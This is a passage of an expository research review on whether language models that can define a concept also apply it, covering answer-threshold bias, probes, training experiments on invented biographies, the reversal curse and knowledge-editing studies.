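| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
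| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The smallest model's margins ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones fairly well but averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. To correct this, Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Changing only the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, though it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

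A different threshold could hardly have done better. If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, the best accuracy on a balanced set is

best accuracy = Φ(z(AUC) / √2)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations and Φ converts it back. For an AUC of 0.887 this gives 80%. The probe classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly, so the threshold accounts for about 31 of the 40 percentage points between the probe and the model's answers.

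Some of the 81% may reflect plausibility rather than logic. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, a probe could still separate valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, probably because many of the edited sentences sounded implausible. The premises mattered more when an edit swapped the roles of two things and kept the same words: the probe's AUC on those conclusions was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The researchers ran this check only on the probe, not on the margin, so it isn't clear how far the corrected answers depend on plausibility.

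### What moves the threshold

The offset depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tried 120 configurations, combining five models with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. In the 90 that used answer words with a relevant meaning, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the margins were more than about two standard deviations from the threshold, accuracy was at chance no matter how well the margins ranked the conclusions.

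Some of this is arithmetic, because a model that always gives the same answer must score 50% on a balanced set. The ranking changed little from prompt to prompt, which is more informative. Within each model, accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the margin's AUC, so each model was about equally good at separating valid from invalid conclusions under prompts that produced very different accuracy.

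Worked examples also moved the threshold. With four of them in the prompt, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.9%. Most of the improvement came from a shift in the margins, whose offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01. The margin separated valid from invalid conclusions only slightly better than before, with its AUC rising from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples also changed the order of the margins somewhat, as the rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79.

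Qwen3-8B failed for another reason. It did worse than Qwen3-4B when it could reply freely, although its margins were just as good and its threshold was well placed. Of its 1,200 replies, 113 contained neither YES nor NO and were scored as errors. It got 93.7% of the remaining questions right, but only 84.8% overall. A benchmark that reported only the overall score would make the larger model look worse at logic, when most of its errors came from not following the answer format.

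The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already showed an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before any training to please human raters, so such training is unlikely to be the only cause of the tendency to answer YES.

### Three diagnoses

Villuri and colleagues use the AUCs of the margin and the probe to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might carry no information about the right label.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Does a new threshold help? |
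|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | Yes |
| Readout misalignment | About 0.5 | High | No |
| Absence | Low | Equally low | No |

In a case of misalignment, the model encodes the right label in a direction almost perpendicular to u, so this information barely affects the margin. Correcting the answers then requires access to the activations, which KAPPA uses. In a case of absence, a linear probe finds no more information about the label in the activations than the margin already contains, so neither correction can recover anything.

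To check that the method does not find hidden knowledge everywhere, the researchers also built a task that a small model should fail. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and then two units up, and the model judges whether a stated final position is correct. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths with the same number of moves. The position alone therefore did not show whether the answer was correct, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

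Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe. Both are close to the chance level of 0.5, so the information was nearly absent. On paths of two or three moves, the values were 0.587 and 0.704. The model had computed some information about the position, but much of it was missing from the margin. By the formula above, the best threshold would raise accuracy only to about 56%.

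An AUC well below 0.5 doesn't fit any of the three diagnoses. It means the margin contains information about the right label but ranks the examples backwards. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, the margin's AUC was 0.03 with one order of the options. Swapping the two answers would correct a reversed ranking, but changing the threshold would not.

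*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports reversed rankings with ordinary answer words too. Laubrock asked the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. A probe separated true from false statements perfectly, but the model's own margins had an AUC of about 0.27, meaning they usually ranked false statements above true ones. After the model was fine-tuned on example dialogues, its margins separated the statements almost perfectly. Laubrock concludes that the base model represented whether the statements were true but did not use this information in its answers.

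The probe's perfect score is weak evidence for this, because every statement in that set was negated. A probe could succeed by detecting whether the city and the country belong together and learning to reverse the result, even if the model itself never took the "not" into account. A probe trained on the same model's activations for statements without "not" tended to label the negated ones backwards. The base model may therefore not have encoded the right verdict, and the probe may have supplied the reversal. Training one probe on a mixture of plain and negated statements would be a better test.

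Laubrock's other main task was to tell human writing from AI writing in German. The post-trained version of Gemma 3 12B usually ranked short chat messages by humans as more AI-like than those by AI, with an AUC of about 0.28. It tended to treat long words and nouns as signs of AI authorship, but the AI messages in this collection relied more on verbs. This looks more like a wrong criterion than a faulty threshold. Another model, OLMo 2 7B, answered much better on newspaper articles after extra training on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, but its ranking of the chat messages became worse than chance. It had apparently learned signs of AI writing that held for news but not for chat.

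### Label bias in other models

Label bias is a model's tendency to favour one answer regardless of the question. Researchers knew about it well before the current debate over hidden knowledge. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3's accuracy could vary from near chance to near the best results of the time, depending on the prompt's wording and the choice and order of its examples. They measured the bias by replacing the test question with a meaningless input such as "N/A", then adjusted the model's probabilities so that every answer was equally likely for that input. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

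That method raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the logic task only to 55.9%, because different meaningless inputs gave very different estimates of the offset. Real questions seem to work better. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, averaged the log-probability of each answer over 100 questions, with each answer correct equally often, then subtracted these averages from the model's scores on new questions. With two answers, this amounts to subtracting the average margin.

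They tested 12 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. On yes-or-no reading questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B improved from 59.0% to 87.9%, while the instruction-trained version improved only from 86.6% to 88.7%. On multiple-choice exam questions, the accuracy of both versions changed by less than one percentage point. Bias therefore accounted for many of the base model's errors on the yes-or-no questions but almost none on the multiple-choice questions.

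A correction also rarely carries over to a new setting. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied one computed for a different prompt format or a different model, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. An experimenter therefore can't measure a model's bias once and remove it from every test.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, looked for label bias in 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini. They switched off written reasoning where they could. One question stated that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asked whether it is true that he might be there. They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer was Yes and those whose correct answer was No, then took the lower figure as its competence. Only nine models scored above 50%.

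That figure makes the stronger models look worse than they are. One type of question states that Savir might be at the party and asks whether it is *false* that he will probably be there. The benchmark counts Yes as correct, because "might" does not imply "probably". But the premise doesn't make the claim false either, so No is a reasonable answer. Opus 4.7 scored only 24.8% on negated questions about invalid inferences, and these questions account for much of its apparent bias towards No.

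On questions without negation, Opus 4.7 accepted 89% of the valid inferences and rejected 87% of the invalid ones, so it favoured neither answer. Qwen3-0.6B accepted almost everything, valid or not, as it had on the logic task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also tended to accept, with 99.4% of the valid inferences and 35.2% of the invalid ones accepted. GPT-5.4-mini tended to reject, accepting 67.1% of the valid inferences and 11.3% of the invalid ones.

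Signal detection theory offers a way to estimate how much of such a pattern comes from the threshold when only the answers are available. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to a model's decisions about when to act. If H is the share of positive examples the model accepts and F the share of negative ones, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the model separates positive from negative examples, and the criterion (c) measures how far its threshold is from the midpoint between the two groups. A negative c means the model is biased towards YES. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the best achievable accuracy is Φ(d′/2).

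For Sonnet 4.6, d′ is 2.9 and c is −1.1. A better threshold could raise its average accuracy across valid and invalid questions from 82% to about 93%. GPT-5.4-mini would improve only from 78% to 80%, so most of its errors come from poor separation between the two groups. These estimates are rough, because the valid and invalid questions test different inferences and one group may simply be harder. Still, they suggest that a misplaced threshold can cause errors even in a large recent model when it answers without reasoning first.

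### Asking for a judgement and measuring probabilities

The margin measures how a model responds to a question about an example. Linguists often skip the question and measure the probability the model assigns to the example itself. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two approaches on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation.

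Hu and Levy tested grammar directly by checking whether a model gave "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". They also asked the model whether each sentence was good English. The direct measurement nearly always gave better results, and the two methods agreed less as the prompts became less like plain word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt does not show that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, since the model must also be able to report it.

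Their yes-or-no questions were a harder test in one respect, though. Under the direct method, the model only had to rank the two sentences correctly. With the yes-or-no questions, it also had to score Yes above No for the good sentence and below No for the bad one. A model biased towards Yes would fail even if its Yes score minus its No score was always higher for the good sentence. When the researchers showed both sentences in one prompt and asked which was better, accuracy rose for every model that had performed above chance.

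Pasternak (2026) removed this disadvantage in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*. He tested 17 models with up to 35 billion parameters on where emphasis belongs in a sentence. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural reply and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. For yes-or-no prompts, Pasternak counted a model as correct if its margin was higher for the natural sentence than for the odd one, so any constant bias cancelled out.

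The smaller models still did worse with prompts than with direct probabilities, so a misplaced threshold can't be the only reason why prompts underestimate them. Some larger Gemma 4 models, however, were much more accurate when asked which of two sentences was better than when measured by direct probabilities. Pasternak suggests that the probability of an emphasised sentence is a noisy measure because models rarely add emphasis unprompted. When he replaced capitals and italics with random symbols, direct probabilities lost proportionally more accuracy than the prompts comparing two sentences, as we would expect if he is right.

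Neither measurement is therefore always the more accurate measure of a model's knowledge. Direct probabilities would not help with most of the concepts in define-and-classify tests. A model may assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, but there is no reason for it to assign a higher probability to a poem because it is a sonnet.

### Applying the test to definitions and examples

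Villuri and colleagues did not ask their models to explain what makes a conclusion valid. They show that a faulty threshold can hide a good ranking, but not how often this happens in models that have just given a correct definition. They tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters, on artificial logic and maze problems in English. On the logic task, the thresholds of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B were already well placed.

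The same test would work on a benchmark like that of Mancoridis and colleagues, where models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. An experimenter would ask the model to define each concept and record the margin for each example. She would calculate the AUC separately for each concept, since the offset may differ between concepts such as sonnets and sunk costs. Then, for each concept, she would fit a threshold on the other concepts and check whether it corrects the labels.

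If the threshold were already well placed, an error rate of 27.5% would correspond to an AUC of about 0.80 under the formula for the best accuracy, and moving the threshold would not reduce the errors. If the AUC were 0.95, a better threshold could reduce the error rate to about 12%, and more than half of the mismatches would have arisen in reading off the answer.

For models that don't reveal their token scores, separate error rates for true and false examples would give a rough estimate. A model that accepts 72.5% of the true examples and 27.5% of the false ones has a criterion of zero, so a new threshold would not help. A model that accepts 99% of the true examples and 54% of the false ones makes the same number of errors on a balanced set, but a better threshold could halve its errors.

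Margins could also help explain why GPT-4o so often rejected its own examples or accepted its own non-examples. If it has conflicting notions of a concept, its margins should often be higher for texts it wrote as non-examples than for those it wrote as examples. If it only has a bias towards one answer, its margins should still be higher for the examples, but both groups should be on the same side of zero.

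Definitions need a different test because a written definition has no single margin. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten visible features of the text, including length and format, predicted correctness about as well as a probe did, and clearly better for Qwen3-4B. A probe that seems to detect whether a model understands its own definition may therefore only detect whether the definition looks complete.

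## Can training store a definition that is recited but not applied?

Moving a threshold can correct a label only if the model has computed something about the example. A model that learned the definition of a sonnet only as a string of words might not have done so. We can't easily tell whether a commercial model has learned a definition this way, because we don't know which definitions and labelled examples its training text contained. Researchers have therefore trained small models on invented facts and altered what already trained models say about real concepts. Both kinds of experiment have produced models that recite something correctly but fail to use it, though this failure does not show that a model stores the same thing twice.

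### Memorising a biography without being able to use it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, made up six-sentence biographies for 100,000 people, covering each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. In one, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

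The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. Its training had included biographies of the people in the second half but no questions about them, so it had to get the answers from the biographies.

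With one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of each attribute in a biography more than 99% of the time, but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because the date always came straight after the name. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, overall accuracy on the test questions rose to 96.6%.

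In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe placed soon after a person's name predicted the employer only about 2% of the time, which is close to guessing. Probing succeeded only at the last token before the employer appeared. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, probes predicted all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them. The first model had associated Meta with the combination of Anya's birthday, home town and degree rather than with her name, so it could continue her biography but could not recall her employer from her name alone.

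The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the test questions, even with only one biography per person.

Training can produce the state that the memorised-text account describes, but the account doesn't fit the define-and-classify benchmarks very well. The model that had only memorised text couldn't answer a direct question about it, whereas the models tested by Mancoridis and colleagues defined haikus and sonnets on request. Textbooks and websites also define a sonnet in many different ways, much like the varied biographies.

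### Recalling a month and judging whether it is even

In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) started with models that could already answer direct questions. After training on five varied biographies per person, these models recalled nearly 100% of birth dates and 98% of majors. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models on questions that required one more step, and again tested them on people who had not appeared in any training question.

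The model was asked whether Anya was born in an even month. She was born in October, the tenth month, so the correct answer is yes. In one form of training, the model always had to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately. In the other, half of the training answers named the birth month before giving "Yes" or "No", and the model could do the same in the test.

They also gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, such as 28 for Communications and 99 for Music. The model had to give the remainder after dividing the score of a person's major by 5 (3 for Anya), or judge whether one person's major was luckier than another's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about new people.

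| Question | People used in fine-tuning | Baseline | Immediate answer | Attribute written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even month? | 2,500 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 77.8 |
| Even month? | 10,000 | 50.0 | 75.9 | 94.2 |
| Even month? | 25,000 | 50.0 | 86.4 | 98.6 |
| Even month? | 50,000 | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Luckiness, remainder after dividing by 5 | 10,000 | 20.0 | 23.6 | 86.4 |
| Luckiness, remainder after dividing by 5 | 50,000 | 20.0 | 31.6 | 99.3 |
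| Luckier of two majors? | 50,000 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |

The rule for months has only 12 entries. With 10,000 people, the model saw over 800 examples for each month and still got about a quarter of the answers wrong. The paper's introduction says that models fail at this task even with 25,000 examples, but "slow to learn" would be a fairer description of a score of 86.4%. For majors, the models had barely begun to learn after 50,000 examples, although they could recall almost everyone's major.

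Once the model writes the month, it has little left to get wrong except the month itself. With 10,000 people, it wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time. If it judged every correct month correctly and guessed for the rest, it would score

0.910 + 0.090 × 0.5 = 0.955

and its actual score was 94.2%. With 2,500 people it wrote the correct month only 64.5% of the time, and the same formula gives about 82%. Nearly half of the errors in immediate answers at that stage may therefore have come from failing to retrieve the month for an unfamiliar kind of question. The results from larger training sets are better evidence that the model had the month and couldn't use it.

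### Why one stored fact is enough

Allen-Zhu and Li did not trace the computation, but the order of a transformer's layers suggests a simpler explanation than the model storing Anya's month in one place for recall and lacking a second copy for judging.

To answer immediately, the model has to get from "Anya" to October and from October to "even" in one pass through 12 layers. The association between Anya and October may emerge only in the late layers, in a form suited to writing the word "October". If the weights that link October to "even" are in earlier layers, the computation has already passed them. When the model writes the month, "October" enters at the first layer as part of the text, and those weights can act on it. On this explanation, the model stores one fact about Anya, which leads to a correct recall or a wrong verdict depending on how many passes the model gets.

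They also found that some models could give a full birth date but not the year alone. The training text wrote dates in the American order, with the year last, so a model could learn to produce "1996" after "October 2" without learning to produce it directly from the name. Here too, a single stored sequence is enough to explain both the success and the failure.

This makes poor transfer between tasks a weaker sign of separate representations. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models to answer questions about birth dates first, accuracy at judging whether a birth month was even rose only from 75.9% to 76.4% with 10,000 people. Recall was already nearly perfect, so the extra training had little to improve. Still, we would also see a lack of transfer between recalling and judging if the model stored a single fact but couldn't retrieve it early enough.

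The experiment is only an indirect model of sonnets, because the model has to recall Anya's month, which is a fact about the example. In a test on poems, the poem is in the prompt and the model has to recall the criteria. Having the example in the prompt may make the task much easier, because the difficulty that Allen-Zhu and Li describe applies to facts in the weights. They note that GPT-4 can say whether the sum of two numbers up to 12 is even without writing out the sum.

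GPT-4 had trouble comparing facts it had to recall. In 2023, the researchers asked it which of two celebrities was born earlier, using people whose birth dates it gave correctly 99% of the time. When it answered without first writing the dates, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that GPT-4 had seen fewer relevant examples for the narrower range. The birth dates in that range are also closer together, so a rough sense of when each person lived would help less. The researchers found similar errors in GPT-4 and Llama 3 in May 2024, but those results don't show how common such errors are in 2026 models.

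### Facts learned in one direction

A model's ability to use a fact can also depend on the order of the words in training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". When all 30 paraphrases of a fact put the name before the description, the largest GPT-3 could produce the exact description from the name half the time, but it never produced the name from the description. When the description came first in training, the model produced the name from the description 96.7% of the time, and the description from the name 0.1% of the time.

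Given a description, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the failure. The failure affected only facts stored in the model's weights, since the model could reverse a statement linking a name to a description when it appeared in the prompt.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the usual explanation of the reversal curse. A model that reads from left to right learns from "A is B" by predicting B after seeing A, so this example doesn't train it to predict A after seeing B. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same result with their biographies. When the model had to name a person from all of the person's attributes, its accuracy was near zero unless the training text had put some attributes before the name.

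The evidence from real facts is less clear-cut. Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. GPT-4's training may have contributed to this gap by discouraging it from identifying private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

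Definitions usually put the name first, as in "a sonnet is a poem of fourteen lines". A model that has learned this sentence may struggle to name the form from a description of it. But the question "Is this poem a sonnet?" contains the name, so the model can retrieve the criteria from the name, as it learned to. The reversal curse may therefore explain why a model can't name a form it can define, but it does not explain why the model wrongly answers NO to this question.

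Later work showed that the reversal curse depends on how a model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, whose training includes filling in blanks in a text, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. They also explain that trillions of words of ordinary text don't solve the problem because most facts are rare, so many will appear in only one order. Some repetition in ordinary text does help, though. *RECALL* (2025) found that phrases that recur in a text can lead a model back to what came before them.

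A model that has learned to reverse facts may still store each direction separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models that had learned to reverse facts by restoring words hidden from their training text. The models succeeded only when training had explicitly made them predict the entity that the reverse question asks for. Probes and distances between representations were more consistent with two separate entries, one for each direction, than with a single fact that works both ways. If this also holds for concepts, a model could learn to define sonnets and to recognise them, and do both well, while storing the two abilities separately.

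### Changing a definition and checking the verdicts

Experimenters can also test whether classification depends on the stored definition by editing a trained model. They change its weights so that it gives a new definition of a concept, then check whether it also classifies examples differently.

*Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConceptEdit, a benchmark for testing edits to a model's definitions of concepts. It has 452 concepts, such as "publisher" and "skyscraper", and 8,767 examples of them from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Each edit replaced a concept's definition with that of another concept. For instance, one edit redefined a military person as someone who rides horses in horse racing or steeplechase racing.

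They changed the weights in three ways. Fine-tuning adjusted one perceptron layer by ordinary training on the new definition. ROME treats a perceptron layer as a table that returns stored information when it receives a name, and rewrites one entry. MEMIT spreads a similar change over several layers. For comparison, they also left the weights unchanged and put the new definition at the start of the prompt. They reset the model after each edit.

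For the verdicts, they asked whether an example belonged to the edited category, starting from examples that they had tried to make sure the model accepted before the edit. Their measure is

instance change = share accepted before the edit − share accepted after it

The table shows results for the version of the test in which the two definitions came from the same broad class. The definition score is the percentage of tokens in the new definition that the model predicted correctly, given the preceding tokens.

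| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat: definition | Llama 2 7B Chat: instance change | Mistral 7B: definition | Mistral 7B: instance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 0.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 92.5 | 32.7 | 96.5 | 10.6 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 30.8 | 95.2 | 16.8 |
| Definition in the prompt | 89.2 | 3.8 | 90.2 | 0.4 |

These instance-change figures are all whole multiples of 1/452, which suggests that the researchers counted one example per concept. If so, fine-tuning changed Llama's verdicts on a net three of the 452 concepts. But it clearly changed the definitions. When Llama wrote them out freely, GPT-4 judged 366 closer to the new definition and 71 closer to the old one. This is about as close as any experiment comes to showing that a model can recite a definition without applying it.

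The model failed the test by not applying the definition, but there was good reason not to apply it. Fine-tuning taught the model one sentence about military people and left in place everything else it had learned about generals, armies and ranks. Someone who read a single dictionary entry that defined military people as jockeys would assume the dictionary was wrong and go on calling Eisenhower a military person.

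The result is still harder to interpret because putting the new definition in Llama's prompt produced a net change of only about 17 verdicts. A model that doesn't apply a definition in its prompt presumably wouldn't apply one in its weights either, so the failure after fine-tuning doesn't show that the weights store definitions separately from whatever produces the verdicts.

The prompt may have led the model to repeat its old verdicts. It included two solved examples, one stating that FrancoAngeli, an Italian press, belongs to the category "publisher". This contradicted the edit when "publisher" was the edited concept. Some of the examples are also wrong, since DBpedia's list of military people includes an infantry regiment and a civil war.

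ROME changed about a third of Llama's verdicts, but the measure counts only whether the model stops accepting old examples. Wang and colleagues did not check whether Llama began to accept jockeys as military people. An edit that garbled the meaning of "military person", or just pushed the model towards NO, would score as well as one that made the model apply the new definition. The result is therefore only tentative evidence that definitions and verdicts share some of the weights ROME altered. Answers can also shift for reasons unrelated to the definition. With the new definition in its prompt, GPT-J accepted more of the old examples than before (an instance change of −18.1%), which the researchers trace to examples it had wrongly rejected at the start.

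*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) applied ROME to Llama 2 7B on the same benchmark, making one edit after another without resetting the model. The definitions changed, but the relation between concepts and their examples mostly did not. After 100 edits, edit success and the model's general abilities were both very low, although ROME still did relatively well after 100 edits to ordinary facts. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) still uses ConceptEdit as a benchmark, but the four models in the original study date from 2019 to 2023.

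### What happens to related facts

Failures of this kind also occur with facts. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether models update facts that follow from an edit. If an edit changes Lionel Messi's team, the model should also change his league, but not his mother's name. They counted only successful edits, and only questions about related facts that the model could answer before the edit.

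After edits to the weights, average accuracy on these questions ranged from 38 to 66% across models including GPT-J and LLaMA 7B. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Popular subjects have more related facts, so the model has more to update after an edit.

If a model kept the related facts somewhere the edit didn't reach, we would expect it to keep giving its old answers. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA and found the old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% the model replied with something like "unknown", and in the rest it produced a wrong answer or unrelated text. Most of the failures were therefore signs of damage rather than of an intact second copy. ConceptEdit's yes-or-no questions couldn't have revealed this difference, because a damaged model still has to answer yes or no.

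Putting the new fact in the prompt worked much better here than it did for definitions. For edits to randomly chosen facts, LLaMA's average accuracy was 82.5% with the fact in the prompt and 48.7% with ROME. The prompt began with "Imagine that", which tells the model to treat the false fact as true. ConceptEdit's prompt only stated the new definition, which may be part of why the models ignored it.

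*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* gives a more basic reason to doubt the methods. The 2025 study edited models with the statement that the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, is English. The edited models then completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but they also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Models edited with the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English still gave it as English. The edit seems to have tied the word "English" to her name regardless of what the sentence meant. If an edit creates only an association between two words, we can't expect the model to draw consequences from it as it would from a belief.

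### Why a successful edit does not show where the knowledge was

Some researchers choose which weights to edit by first locating the fact. The best-known method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. The experimenter adds noise to a name in the prompt, so that the model no longer gives the right answer, and then restores one activation, or a few from neighbouring layers, from the undisturbed run:

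tracing effect = P(right answer, with activation restored) − P(right answer, with noise only)

For example, a model might give "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, but only 0.001 after noise disturbs the landmark's name. If restoring the original activations around layer 6 brings back most of the probability, those activations carry the information.

Wang and colleagues traced the concept "publisher" in Llama 2 in this way and found a different pattern when the model defined the concept than when it assigned an example to a category. They suggest this could explain why editing methods change definitions more readily than classifications.

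That inference assumes that editing works best where tracing locates the information, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that it does not. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and used ROME to edit each one at different layers. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual layer, and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

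ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. This is also the main difficulty with locating knowledge by editing, because when an edit succeeds at nearly every layer, its success at one layer can't show that the model had stored the fact there. Tracing also poorly predicted the success of other editing methods and of attempts to erase or strengthen a fact, and it explained at most about another 3% of the variation.

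Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit may override a fact without replacing it. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough signal from one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others. They did not test this explanation. If it is correct, an edit could leave the original definition of "publisher" intact and add a signal that overrides it only when the model is asked for a definition. The verdicts would then stay the same, even if the model had originally used the same stored knowledge for definitions and verdicts.

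### What a failed edit can prove

The fine-tuning results support the conclusion that Llama's verdicts did not depend on the definition it recited, because the definition changed in most cases and the verdicts almost never did. This is evidence against the idea that the model classifies an example by retrieving its textbook definition and applying it. The results don't show whether the two tasks share other knowledge of the concept. They also don't establish a double dissociation, which would require another edit that changed the verdicts and left the definition alone.

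A failed edit would be stronger evidence of separate storage if the same model changed its verdicts when the new definition was in the prompt. That would show that the model could apply the definition and that the question called for it. The edited definition would also have to hold under paraphrase and negation, to show that the edit did more than associate words. Recording the verdicts' logit margins for old examples, new examples and unrelated items would also help. If the model had adopted the new definition of a military person, the margins should rise for jockeys and fall for generals, whereas a bias towards NO would lower all the margins.

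A researcher could test this without editing a model by adapting the design of the biography experiments. Suppose she invents 200 kinds of poem and trains a model on varied definitions of all of them, but on labelled examples of only 100. She then asks the model to define the other 100 kinds and to classify examples of them. Correct labels would show that the model can apply a definition it has only read. If the model could state the criteria but labelled the examples wrongly, she could put the definitions in the prompt. If the labels then improved, that would mean the model can apply the criteria but fails to retrieve them in time, as with Anya's month. If they stayed wrong, the model had not learned to recognise features such as rhyme and metre, and storing the definition differently would not have helped.

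## Do explaining and classifying use the same internal representation?

Fine-tuning changed Llama's definitions but left its classifications almost unchanged, a result that can't show what representations the two tasks normally share. Researchers can look for shared representations more directly by comparing and altering activations while a model runs. So far they have mostly done this for closely related tasks, such as computing a sum and checking it, or naming a passage's language and continuing the passage. Their results suggest that models use the same representation of a concept to name it, recall facts about it and reason with it, but that some judgements rely on other activation patterns that carry the same information. It is still unknown whether a model uses the same representation to define a sonnet and to judge whether a poem is one.

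### Tests of sameness

An experimenter could ask the model to explain many poetic forms, record its residual stream just before each answer, and train a probe to predict how many lines the form requires. She could then apply the same probe, without retraining it, when the model classifies poems. If the probe predicts fourteen when the question is about sonnets and five when it is about limericks, the model represents the required number of lines in the same format during both tasks.

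The probe should predict a criterion, such as the line count, rather than the name of the form, because the name appears in both prompts and the probe could succeed by detecting the word. It should also work on forms that were missing from its training, since otherwise it could succeed by recognising each form and memorising its line count. A probe trained on one task can fail on the other even if the model encodes the line count identically in both, because prompts that call for a paragraph and prompts that call for YES or NO shift the activations in different directions. Subtracting each task's average activation removes most of this shift.

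Activation patching would test whether the shared pattern affects the model's answers. Suppose an experimenter tells the model that a certain book defines sonnets as having fifteen lines, then asks for the book's definition. In a separate prompt, the experimenter asks whether a fourteen-line poem is a sonnet, and copies an activation from the first run into this one. If the model now rejects the poem, the pattern that would have shaped the definition can also shape the classification. Copying from a prompt about haikus to one about sonnets would be less informative, because a patch in an early layer does little more than replace "sonnet" with "haiku".

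She could also remove the pattern and check that the model's definitions and labels both get worse. Any large enough disruption would have that effect, so she would need to check that the model can still define and classify haikus.

A double dissociation would be evidence of separate representations. It might look like this, with invented figures:

| | Correct definitions of a sonnet | Correct labels for poems |
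|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 95% | 85% |
| Pattern A removed | 40% | 84% |
| Pattern B removed | 94% | 55% |

Removing pattern B leaves the definitions intact but reduces the labels to near-chance accuracy, so definitions aren't simply more fragile than labels. But even together, the two results wouldn't rule out shared knowledge at an earlier stage. Pattern A might put the criteria into words and pattern B might turn a verdict into YES or NO, with both drawing on the same stored criteria. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to show that each removal takes effect before the model starts preparing its output.

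### Knowing that bananas are yellow

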